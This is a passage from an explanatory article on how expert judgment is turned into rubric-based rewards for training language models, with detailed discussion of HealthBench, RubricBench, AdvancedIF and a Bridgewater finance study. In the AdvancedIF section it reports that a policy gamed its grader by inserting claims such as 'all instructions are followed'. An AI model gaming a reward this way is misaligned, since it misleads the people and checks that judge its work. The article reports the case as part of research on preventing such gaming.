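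The 1.1-point lead over the physicians' criteria is too small to mean much. In another comparison in the paper, a policy trained with what appears to be the same kind of rubric scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, so differences of about a point may be due to chance or minor changes in the setup. Having a reference answer gives a larger advantage of 3.9 points.

This is probably because the reference answer already contained the expert knowledge. A physician who writes a good reply to the headache question has already decided which warning signs to mention, and a model can turn those decisions into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics written with reference answers helped graders pick the better of two responses more often than rubrics written without them. However, that test was somewhat circular, because the better response in each pair was an answer approved by a practitioner,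 and the rubrics may have been written from the same answer.

A reference answer can supply only the expertise its author put into it. One of the science prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (not a word, but probably meant as "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence: "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." OpenAI's o3-mini expanded it into a rubric with 24 positive points. The reference answer would earn only 5 of them. Another 4 go to responses that explain how immulcifiers work, so the model turned a mistake in the prompt into a requirement, as in the SQL example.

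### Does a stronger model write better criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues also compared six models as rubric writers, without reference answers. They trained a policy on each model's rubrics:

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

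The paper concludes that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. The table supports this only loosely, since the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 32 billion. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger difference than that between the best and worst rubric writers in the table.

The strongest of these old models came within a point of the physicians' criteria, and today's frontier models might do better. But in RubricBench, the much newer Gemini-3-Pro still gained 22 points from human criteria, so a more capable model may write criteria that improve results on typical medical questions without fixing the failures on misleading ones.

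### Learning from comparisons and similar tasks

Developers can also give a model pairs of preferred and rejected responses and have it derive criteria from the contrast, as Liu and colleagues do in *OpenRubrics*. The model has to infer why one response was preferred. RubricBench tested a prompt based on this method and got poor results, but the prompt showed the model only the instruction, so those results aren't evidence against contrasting responses. *Chasing the Tail* offers better evidence, since criteria drawn from comparisons between strong answers trained better policies. The comparisons have to be sound, though, because if annotators preferred a response for its confident tone, the model may write a criterion that rewards confidence.

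A model can also borrow from rubrics that experts have written for similar prompts. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model each new HealthBench question, along with the 20 most similar questions and their physician-written rubrics. They then scored physicians' answers with the rubrics the model wrote, and measured how closely those scores followed the scores from the physicians' own rubrics.

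| How the model wrote the rubrics | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| With random examples | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| After training to imitate physicians' rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| With rubrics from similar questions | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians' own criteria | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Similar examples worked better than random ones, and better than training the model on physicians' rubrics. They reduced the share of missed criteria from 56% to 41% and the share of unmatched criteria from 56% to 42%. The correlation is still only moderate, and it describes scores across different questions, while GRPO compares responses to the same question.

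The negative average in the first row is odd because the answers being scored came from physicians. One of the paper's examples suggests a cause. A woman in labor at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Given only the question, the model wrote five criteria together worth 17 points and five penalties together worth −17. But it worded every penalty as good behavior, such as "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications", so under HealthBench's rule a reply would lose points for behaving well. A flawless reply would score (17 − 17)/17, or 0, while one that met the five criteria but made all five mistakes would score 1.

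With rubrics from similar questions, the model got four of its five penalties right. The fifth subtracts 10 points from any reply that "avoids recommending unsafe or unproven interventions". A policy trained on this rubric would be rewarded for giving dangerous advice. A reader without medical training could catch such an error, so it makes sense to check the sign of each point value before experts review the content.

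Borrowed examples also made the rubrics more repetitive, with the share of overlapping pairs of criteria rising from 13% to 17%. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address this by repeatedly splitting coarse criteria into finer ones, then removing any that are redundant or misaligned. Splitting should also reduce undeserved credit for partly met requirements.

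Removing redundant criteria can make a rubric undervalue the most important advice. In the labor example, three criteria in the model's rubric cover transfer to a better-equipped facility, and at least four in the physicians' rubric involve it. A reply that never recommended the transfer would lose slightly more than half the available points under either rubric: 30 of 57 under the model's and 39 of 75 under the physicians'. If a filter merged the overlapping criteria without adding up their weights, the transfer would count for much less.

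### Fitting criteria to expert writing

Experts have already published many good examples of some kinds of work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used such examples to correct the criteria. The researchers, most of them at Meta, removed one section from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 which version was better. The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

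*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) provides similar evidence from another field. Two older models rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than those of the papers' own authors, but the study's 25,139 expert ratings did not support that judgment.

Li and colleagues found that the original rubrics listed the claims, methods and results of the whole paper. The rubrics therefore rewarded a section that restated everything and penalized a human author for leaving things out on purpose. The same bias toward adding content lengthened the medical policies' answers.

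To correct it, they revised the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. A model writes a rubric for each missing section, following the current instructions.
2. A grader scores the expert's section and the AI-written one against that rubric.
3. A second model sees the difference in scores and the cases where the expert lost, and revises the instructions to favor the expert.
4. The process repeats, with a limit on the length of the instructions so that they can't simply accumulate requirements.

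At first, the expert sections scored 4.2 points lower than the AI-written ones on papers held out from the process. After five rounds, they scored 2.8 points higher. The new criteria rewarded careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

About three quarters of this change came from lower scores for the AI-written text, so the criteria might only have been detecting AI writing. To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of different quality. Well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, average ones 0.95 higher and poorly written ones 0.37 higher. Criteria that only detected AI writing would probably not have separated the human papers in this way.

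But the criteria also depended on the model they were fitted against, so criteria that separate experts from one model may not separate them from another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with the first set, then fitted a second set to the weaknesses that remained. Training had lowered the model's score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0, where the human originals score 10. Yet seven of the nine other models in the comparison outscored the human originals on that set.

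After a second round of training, the policy scored at least 9.6 on all three sets the researchers had fitted. It had scored 8.1 before training, and the best frontier model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 9.4. The policy had trained on two of the three sets, so this comparison favors it. Results in other kinds of writing varied widely. After one round, the score for continuing stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 on the Wikipedia sections. Li and colleagues suspect the training grader was too weak for that task.

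Even the story criteria missed sentence length, which a few lines of code can measure. The trained policy's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the authors' prose. Adding a reward for matching the human text on such features brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

The researchers also compared outputs themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the trained policy to the original Qwen model in 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and in 19 of 20 story continuations. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments were the human evidence behind a claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, to have "solved the AI slop problem". The results are unlikely to be luck, and they support a clear improvement over the original model. They fall well short of showing a solution, because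 the judges had designed the method, knew what kind of writing it encouraged, and compared the policy only with its starting point, not with expert writing.

### When experts need to write the criteria

If good expert answers already exist, a model can probably write most of the criteria from them. Experts still need to check the result, because their answers leave out much of what they would look for in someone else's. When Dhole and Agichtein scored physicians' HealthBench answers against the physicians' criteria, the average was only 37%. A small model did the grading, so the exact figure is uncertain, but when asked for criteria, the physicians clearly listed requirements that their own answers did not meet.

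Having experts write the criteria matters more when the right response is to refuse, ask a question or do only part of what the user wants, and for mistakes that only a specialist would think to name. In the labor example, the model's rubric refers to "unsafe or unproven interventions". The physicians' rubric lists specific errors that a grader can check for without knowing any obstetrics. It takes off 10 points for advising someone to pull hard on the baby's head when the shoulders are stuck, and another 10 for suggesting maneuvers that a woman in labor can't perform on herself.

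Experts may not have to write complete rubrics to make this difference. With two human criteria per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred response in 75% of RubricBench pairs, compared with 58% when it used a full rubric it wrote itself. With eight human criteria, it reached 85%. A developer with a limited budget could ask experts for the few criteria that decide whether a response is acceptable, and let a model supply the routine ones. None of these studies trained a policy on such a mixture, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to training.

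## How is expert judgment turned into a reward?

Experts can shape a reward in several ways, each of which records a different part of what they know. They can write a whole rubric, set weights, answer the questions themselves, mark answers against a standard, choose between two answers, or correct a model's draft.

| Contribution | What it captures | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Reasons that a grader can apply to any response | Hours per task, and experts must put their standards into words |
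| Weights | Which requirements matter most | Little extra time, but the numbers are hard to justify |
| Example answers | Choices the expert makes without explaining them | A full piece of work per task, which shows only one acceptable answer |
| Verdicts on answers | How the expert applies a standard to real cases | Quick to give, but training a grader takes thousands |
| Comparisons | Preferences the expert may be unable to explain | A reward model needs many, and the reasons go unrecorded |
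| Corrections of a model's work | The points on which the model is wrong | Little writing, but an expert may accept a plausible draft |

### From a vague remark to a criterion

Suppose a company wants to know whether to end a supply contract before its prices rise on 1 March. A model writes six pages on the history of the termination clause, and a partner at the company's law firm comments, "This memo misses the point." A grader can't apply that remark to the next memo, so a developer has to question the partner further:

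1. *Ask what was missing.* The partner replies that the memo never tells the client what to do.
2. *Draft a criterion.* "Gives the client a clear recommendation" is a start, but readers may disagree about whether "termination may be worth exploring" is clear.
3. *Make it specific.* "States whether the client should give notice before 1 March" is something a grader without legal training can check.
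4. *Try it on good memos.* One of them explains that the answer depends on whether the client has accepted a delivery this year, and asks. It fails the criterion, so the partner adds "or names the missing fact on which the decision depends".
5. *Set the weight.* The partner gives this criterion 9 points and a summary of the clause's history 1 point.

*PRBench*, Scale AI's collection of law and finance tasks, has similar rules. Each criterion must be correct, test one thing, include all the information a grader needs, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Together, the criteria must cover a perfect response without repeating each other. The expert sets each criterion's weight by choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, important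 ones 4 to 7, and slightly important ones 1 to 3.

The partner's criterion covers only one way of missing the point. The partner could have made the same remark about a memo that recommended giving notice but overlooked that the client has no other supplier. The partner was also judging the whole memo, including six unnecessary pages, but a policy can meet the criterion by keeping those pages and adding one sentence.

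### HealthBench: criteria for every conversation

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger suite of medical tests, describes the main steps:

1. Physicians listed the types of situation that the conversations should cover.
2. Language models wrote most of the conversations from that list. Others came from physicians who had deliberately tried to make models fail, and from a Google dataset of common health searches.
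3. OpenAI filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency.
4. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, producing 48,562 different criteria in all.

The physicians gave each criterion a nonzero point value from −10 to +10. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The median conversation has 11 criteria.

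Another 34 criteria, called *consensus criteria*, apply to many conversations and cover critical behaviors such as recommending emergency care. Several physicians validated each one. To provide data for testing graders, 186 of the physicians also marked model responses against these criteria, producing 60,896 verdicts.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, used 41,180 of HealthBench's criteria. About 85% of them each applied to only one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid. That 30% is a larger share than in many model-written rubrics, which suggests that physicians can name specific mistakes when asked.

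*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without a transparent rationale, and that nothing links the criteria to medical evidence. The first objection matters for training because the weights can determine whether a dangerous reply scores higher than a safe one. The objection about evidence may be less serious. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, compared 985 clinical criteria from HealthBench Professional, a later set based on clinicians' chats, with guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the matching, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%, so the number of real contradictions is uncertain.

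### AdvancedIF: experts who teach the rubric writer and the grader

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write criteria as experts did and another to apply the criteria, so that experts didn't have to write a rubric for every training prompt. Most of the researchers were at Meta, which hired a company called Surge to provide the experts. The experts judged whether responses followed complicated instructions, so they didn't need to be physicians or lawyers.

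For the benchmark, the experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a rubric for each, with about 7.6 criteria on average. Each prompt's author also wrote its criteria, so that they would reflect what the author wanted, and other people then reviewed them. The team kept only prompts on which a model had failed to follow the instructions.

Training took four steps:

1. *Teach a model to write criteria.* Experts wrote rubrics for several thousand other prompts, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick learned to imitate them. Its overlap with rubrics it hadn't seen rose from an F1 of 0.639 to 0.790.
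2. *Teach a model to grade.* Experts marked responses against each criterion and justified every verdict. A second copy of Maverick imitated these judgments on about 5,000 prompts. It then practiced on about 14,000 prompts with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the experts' verdicts.
3. *Train the policy.* People wrote the training prompts, but the first model supplied the criteria and the second graded the responses. The policy was another copy of Maverick.
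4. *Add criteria against gaming.* In early runs, the policy inserted claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one requiring that the response not break off in its last sentence.

Step 2 turns expert judgment into a verifiable reward by using the expert's verdict as an answer key for the grader. The grader's agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.723 without this training, so Meta could have got a similar grader by using an existing reasoning model.

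The policy's score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 on AdvancedIF and from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. On IFEval it hardly changed. A separate model, o3-mini, graded the first two benchmarks, so the quirks of the training grader probably don't explain the whole gain. The experts' contribution is harder to determine. He et al. support the trained grader and the two extra criteria with examples of gaming, but report no scores for policies trained without these components.

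They also found that rewarding only responses that met every criterion worked better than partial credit, scoring 58.1 compared with 53.6. The benchmark also counts a response only if it meets every criterion, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for partial credit. Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 compared with 56.4.

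### Vanguard: reasons for a hundred grades

Bansal and colleagues needed far fewer expert judgments for their search-query model at Vanguard, because they wrote one rubric for all queries:

1. *Grade examples.* They chose about 100 pairs of questions and rewritten queries. Some queries copied the question and others changed it, and some found the answer while others missed it. An expert saw the passages that each query retrieved and graded from 0 to 2 how well they answered the question.
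2. *Explain the grades.* The expert also scored the query from 0 to 2 on the four qualities that the reward later used.
3. *Write instructions for the grader.* The four qualities became weighted criteria with a description of each score. For intent, 0 means that the query loses the original meaning, 1 that it drifts somewhat, and 2 that it keeps the meaning fully.
4. *Test the rubric before training.* The researchers compared the grader's scores with the experts' grades. They also checked that it ranked good queries above copied questions and queries that missed the answer.

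The fourth step is the most worth copying because a rubric that puts known examples in the wrong order takes very little work to fix before training.

Bansal and colleagues don't report how often the rubric's results matched the experts' judgments, so it is unclear how demanding this test was. They describe the validation grades as held out, but they also drew examples for the grader's instructions from the 100 graded pairs. If the two sets overlapped, the instructions already contained some of the answers.

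The criteria, like the questions, were general, and Vanguard would replace them in a specialist field. It is also unclear whether the criteria came from the experts' reasons, because the annotation form already listed the four qualities and had no place to record any other reason for disliking a query.

If a mistake occurs in 1% of queries, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of not including it. Bansal and colleagues warn that any blind spot in a small group of experts can pass into the trained model, and recommend rechecking the rubric whenever the experts, the documents or the field change.

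### What experts leave unsaid

People often have know-how they can't fully explain, which philosophers call *tacit knowledge*. A physician may sense that a reply will alarm a patient without being able to say which phrase is responsible. A written criterion captures only what the physician can express.

Applying even a good criterion takes some judgment. In *PRBench*, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but when pairs of experts applied criteria to the same responses, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.589. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that experts agree more easily on the wording of a criterion than on whether a response meets it.

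Example answers don't solve the problem, as physicians' low scores on HealthBench's criteria suggested. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark from Alibaba, physicians answered 285 cases, and other physicians marked the answers against 30 criteria per case. The average answer met about 10. A likely reason is that experts write short answers. Those in *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500.

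Frontier models met 40% to 52% of the *ClinConsensus* criteria and physicians met 34%, but a model graded the models' answers while physicians graded the physicians' answers. The models' higher scores don't show that they give better advice. A physician who writes a 94-word answer has decided what this patient needs to hear, and a checklist of 30 equally weighted items gives no credit for that decision. Example answers show what an expert chose to say but not why, so developers may want the same experts to write both answers and criteria.

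Showing experts a draft can help them remember what they would otherwise leave out. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians checked each draft rubric for missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks, then reviewed revised versions until they had no more changes. They also removed criteria that fitted the original physician's answer too closely. Reviewers may lose patience and stop while they still have objections.

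Overall grades can reveal information that the criteria leave out, such as how much each criterion counts. Rao and Callison-Burch used a dataset of 1,240 chemistry answers in which teaching assistants had marked 27 criteria and given overall scores. The dataset didn't include the criteria's weights, so they estimated them by finding the values that, when added up for the criteria an answer met, came closest to its overall score. On three of the four questions, the weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the scores, and most were close to whole numbers, presumably because the assistants had followed a points scheme.

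A developer could do the same with a partner's ratings of legal memos. The fit would almost certainly be worse, but that would be useful. If two memos meet the same criteria and the partner rates one much higher, the difference points to something nobody has written down.

### What to do when experts disagree

Even qualified experts applying the same criteria often disagree. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench's graded cases. In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

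Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes in HealthBench. Besides the small effect of individual physicians' strictness, the criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, and 81.8% depended on the particular case or remained unexplained. Physicians had also labeled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
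| The medical answer is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, physicians did not disagree more when the medicine itself was uncertain. Developers can avoid some disagreement by adding the missing fact to the prompt, unless they want to test whether the policy asks for it. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

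When experts still disagree, the developer has to choose a rule for combining their judgments. Suppose two lawyers think a client should settle a dispute and a third would go to trial. They score three replies, and the last three columns show each reply's reward under different rules.

| Reply | Lawyers 1 and 2 | Lawyer 3 | Average | Majority's score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends settling | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
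| Recommends a trial | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Explains both, recommends neither | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging the scores and taking the majority's score give different rewards, but standard GRPO turns both into the same advantages because it divides by the spread of the rewards. Either rule trains the policy to recommend settling. Taking the lowest score trains it to avoid making a recommendation, which is what the partner complained about in the earlier memo. With only one lawyer on each side, all three replies would average 0.6, so averaging would teach the policy nothing.

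Averaging experts' judgments or taking the majority makes most sense when they disagree because of random error. If each physician independently gives the typical verdict 87% of the time, as in the earlier HealthBench calculation, a majority of three gives it 95% of the time. But three verdicts cost three times as much as one, and few datasets have enough for a majority. In HealthBench, 94% of the graded cases have exactly two verdicts, so there is no majority when the physicians disagree.

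Experts can also vote on which criteria to keep, but voting may remove specialist knowledge. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each draft criterion and suggest changes, and a criterion needs two votes to be kept. If only the hematologist on a panel understands why a blood test matters, the other two may reject the criterion that mentions it. A discussion would give the hematologist a chance to explain. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) plans a process closer to discussion, in which physicians will mark each criterion as keep, edit, delete or unsure, then settle their differences in writing before the rubric becomes final.

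Separate rewards are better when experts disagree about values. The two lawyers who prefer a settlement may dislike risk more than the third. A developer could write one version of the prompt in which the client wants certainty and another in which the client will accept risk, and grade each using the criteria of the lawyer or lawyers who share that attitude. The policy then learns to take the client's attitude into account, and the training data make explicit a choice that belongs to the client.

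Dropping disputed items is the easiest option, and leaving out responses on which two model graders strongly disagreed improved one HealthBench policy. But dropping items on which experts disagree would remove more of some topics than others. Physicians split on 30% of HealthBench's cases about seeking more information and 26% of those about emergency referrals, compared with 19% of those about expressing uncertainty, so the policy would lose the most training on when to ask a question or send someone to hospital.

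Under a majority vote, two physicians can overrule a third who thinks a reply could kill a patient. It is safer to let the third physician veto the reward until all three have discussed the case, even if some good replies go unrewarded in the meantime.

### Who counts as an expert?

The developer, or a company it hires, usually decides whose judgment goes into the reward. Scale AI required the lawyers in *PRBench* to have a law degree. Its finance experts needed a master's degree, a CFA charter (a professional qualification in investment) or at least six years' experience. The company also checked résumés and tested candidates. Such screening excludes unqualified people, but it doesn't determine whose priorities the reward should reflect. For example, a patient may care more than a physician does about getting a short answer.

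The choice of experts can also change the standard. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, because 10 was the average for physicians' answers. Of the 135 physicians in the group that wrote and scored those answers, 80 were residents, who are still training in their specialty. A more senior group might have produced a different threshold.

Some criteria are correct only in certain countries. Under the general guidance for *ClinConsensus*, responses should prefer Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, and only later those written mainly for Western populations. This is sensible for patients in China but could mislead patients elsewhere. HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, but Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85% of the benchmark's conversations are in English and that rare diseases account for only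 4.7% of its mentions of disease.

*JHealthBench-L* shows how much the right grading criteria can depend on the country. Specialists adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japan. For example, they replaced foreign emergency numbers with 119 and changed which type of heparin a response should recommend for patients who temporarily stop taking warfarin. On the criteria that changed, the adapted version and a literal translation produced different verdicts 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated the same assessment. The ranking of models stayed similar, so most of these errors would not be visible on a leaderboard, but a policy trained on the literal translation would learn from each of them.

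### Experts who use AI

GPT-5.5 drafted changes to the criteria for the Japanese specialists and cited Japanese sources for them. The specialists accepted its version of 80.7% of the criteria, rewrote 4.4% from scratch, and mostly kept the plain translation for the rest. Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion without knowing who or what had written it. They flagged 5.0% of the accepted drafts, 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations.

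The drafts were therefore good, but the task suited a model because HealthBench's physicians had already decided what mattered in each conversation, and the model mainly had to find the Japanese equivalent. Restructuring criteria and changing weights still required the specialists' judgment.

Undisclosed use is more worrying because a developer might pay for a lawyer's judgment and receive criteria from a chatbot, with the omissions and literal readings that Zhang and colleagues found in model-written rubrics. It is unclear how often this happens. To check for it, a developer could have a model write a rubric for each prompt, look for close matches with the expert's rubric, and ask the expert to explain the criteria they share.

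### What expert criteria cost

Developers often buy expert judgments from other companies, and the prices can be secret. Meta worked with Surge. Alibaba gives only an approximate total cost for *ClinConsensus*, about 1.6 million yuan (a little over $200,000), because its vendors' contract terms are confidential. The total covers 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, or roughly 640 yuan per case and 21 yuan per criterion.

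Alibaba also estimates that each case took 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty, and another 2 to 4 hours to review. That comes to 35,000 to 40,000 hours across all the cases, so the physicians would have earned 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or about $6. This seems too low for hospital physicians, so either the estimate of hours is too high or the total leaves out some of the cost.

If the hours are roughly right, few developers could afford to have experts write every rubric for a large training run. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical policies on 12,519 prompts. At 10 hours each, the rubrics would take one physician about 60 years of full-time work. Writing criteria for an existing prompt should be faster than also inventing the case, but even at one hour each, the rubrics would take about six years.

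## Does specification by experts matter more than model size?

In this kind of training, one model often writes the criteria, another grades, and a third is the policy. A developer could make any of them larger instead of paying experts, so the claim that expert specification matters more than model size has to be tested for each. The answer also depends on which sizes are compared. Expert criteria might help more than increasing a model from 30 billion to 200 billion parameters, but less than increasing it from 1 billion to 30 billion. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so comparisons with those models are about capability rather than size.

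### A weak grader with good criteria

RubricBench offers the clearest support for the claim. It tests how often graders choose the better of two responses. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of seven graders, was right in 73.4% of pairs when it used human-written criteria. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the seven at using its own criteria, was right in only 60.4%. Two human-written criteria per prompt were enough to raise GPT-4o-mini to 64.5%, still above Gemini-3-Pro's 60.4%.

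A stronger grader also helped. Human criteria added 26.7 points to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini-3-Flash added another 11.9, bringing it to 85.3%. The criteria therefore raised accuracy more than twice as much as the stronger model did, but the best result needed both. The choice among the six graders stronger than GPT-4o-mini made little difference, since with human criteria they all scored between 82.5% and 85.3%.

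The benefit also depends on how many requirements the prompt leaves out. Human criteria raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by 66 points on safety prompts but by only 11 on instruction-following prompts, which already state most of their requirements.

Unlike RubricBench, two other experiments train a policy. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts and criteria fixed and changed only the grader. The policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter grader was about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter grader or a frontier model from Anthropic. The frontier grader favored long responses, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often.

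In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best grader was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, attached to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It trained a better policy than a larger model that wrote out its verdicts, and a blind human audit supported this result. Larger probes did worse in training, possibly because they gave most responses in a group nearly the same high score.

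Some graders are inadequate. For example, GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes eventually made Scale AI's medical policy worse. But a grader's size is a poor predictor of whether it will be adequate.

### Experts against a larger criteria writer

The claim that expert specification matters more than model size has less support when the larger model writes the criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, physicians' criteria did no better than criteria a model wrote from reference answers. Access to those answers raised the score by 3.9 points, slightly more than the choice of model did, so the expertise that helped came from the answers.

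Other fields give similar results. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares sources of criteria for open-ended writing, with three DeepSeek models as the writers. Criteria from the model LongCat-Flash-Chat led to higher scores than the human reference criteria for all three writers, though only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 (0.809 compared with 0.803). Criteria from DeepSeek-R1 led to slightly lower scores than the human criteria for two of the writers.

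*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on criteria from several sources. The policy trained on the benchmark's own criteria did not come first on any of the six reported scores. The study suggests that criteria can match a test perfectly and still be poor for training, for example because they are too coarse.

Experts can also supply the specification without knowing it, through work they have already published. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) extracted criteria automatically from research papers and used them to train a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of their annotations.

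### Bridgewater's investors

The most detailed evidence about the policy comes from finance. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, trained a model to sort documents as investors at the hedge fund Bridgewater would. They worked with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

Three of the model's six tasks were to decide whether a news article was relevant to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signaled the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helped answer an investor's question. The other three were to separate useful content from boilerplate in research documents and emails. The investors found these decisions easy but had trouble explaining them. For instance, they considered an article on Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant to US markets but one on his threat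 of new tariffs on China relevant.

The researchers first tested five frontier models with a prompt that only stated each task, then with instructions written by the investors. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

| Model | Plain prompt | Expert instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% | 28.6 |
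| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% | 32.4 |

The instructions added 29 points on average, while the best and worst models differed by less than five points with either prompt, so the instructions mattered more than the choice among these models. However, all five were frontier models released within four months of each other and were probably similar in capability, so the test doesn't show whether a much smaller model could have used the instructions as well.

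Some of the gain also came from changing the question so that the models could label an article "relevant but uninteresting". For example, a small company's stock market listing is relevant to finance but too minor to interest Bridgewater's investors. The plain prompt hadn't told the models that the investors cared about this distinction.

### How the labels were made

The investors wanted at least 80% accuracy, which no frontier model reached, so the researchers trained their own model. They needed thousands of judgments but couldn't afford to have investors make them all. They used this procedure instead:

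1. *Buy cheap labels.* Vendors supplied labels from people who were not experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and the models' written reasoning revealed that many of the labels were wrong.
2. *Look for disagreements.* The researchers trained a model on the labels and had it label the same documents again. A model that can't reproduce a label it has trained on has probably met a difficult case or a mistake.
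3. *Send only those cases to experts.* The investors reviewed the documents on which the model and the vendors disagreed.
4. *Train on the corrected labels.* The researchers kept a separate set of documents for the final test.

This saves expert time, but it can miss systematic mistakes. If the vendors had consistently marked small listings as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and those documents would never have reached an investor.

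### The training recipe and the result

The researchers chose the open model Qwen3-235B as the policy. Standard GRPO improved it greatly, but not to 80%. According to Bridgewater, three changes made up the difference:

- *The order of the tasks.* Each batch contained a single task, and the tasks took turns. This improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks within each batch.
- *The update rule.* A different formula, CISPO, limited how strongly any one token could influence an update, with separate limits for increases and decreases. This added 10.1%.
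- *A teacher.* Training penalized the policy for moving away from a teacher model. Every 20 steps, the current policy became the new teacher if its accuracy on validation data had reached a new high. This added 3.1% over keeping the original model as the teacher.

The trained model reached 84.7%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best frontier model tested. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes and cost 13.8 times less per task.

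Expert labels alone can't explain this lead. If alternating the tasks added 12.1% to the finished recipe's accuracy, the model would have scored 72.6% without it if that figure means percentage points, or 75.6% if it means a relative gain, and both scores are below GPT-5.5's. It is also unclear how much the investors' corrections contributed, because Bridgewater gives no figure for how poorly the uncorrected labels performed.

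The labels also gave these tasks an answer key. Once an investor has marked an article as relevant, a program can check the policy's answer against that label. The experiment therefore shows that expert judgment can supply ground truth where none existed, but it provides little evidence about grading a long memo that could be good in many ways.

Outsiders can't easily check the result, since the labels come from Bridgewater's own investors. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison is not independent and that both companies have an interest in the outcome.

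### The same model with better labels

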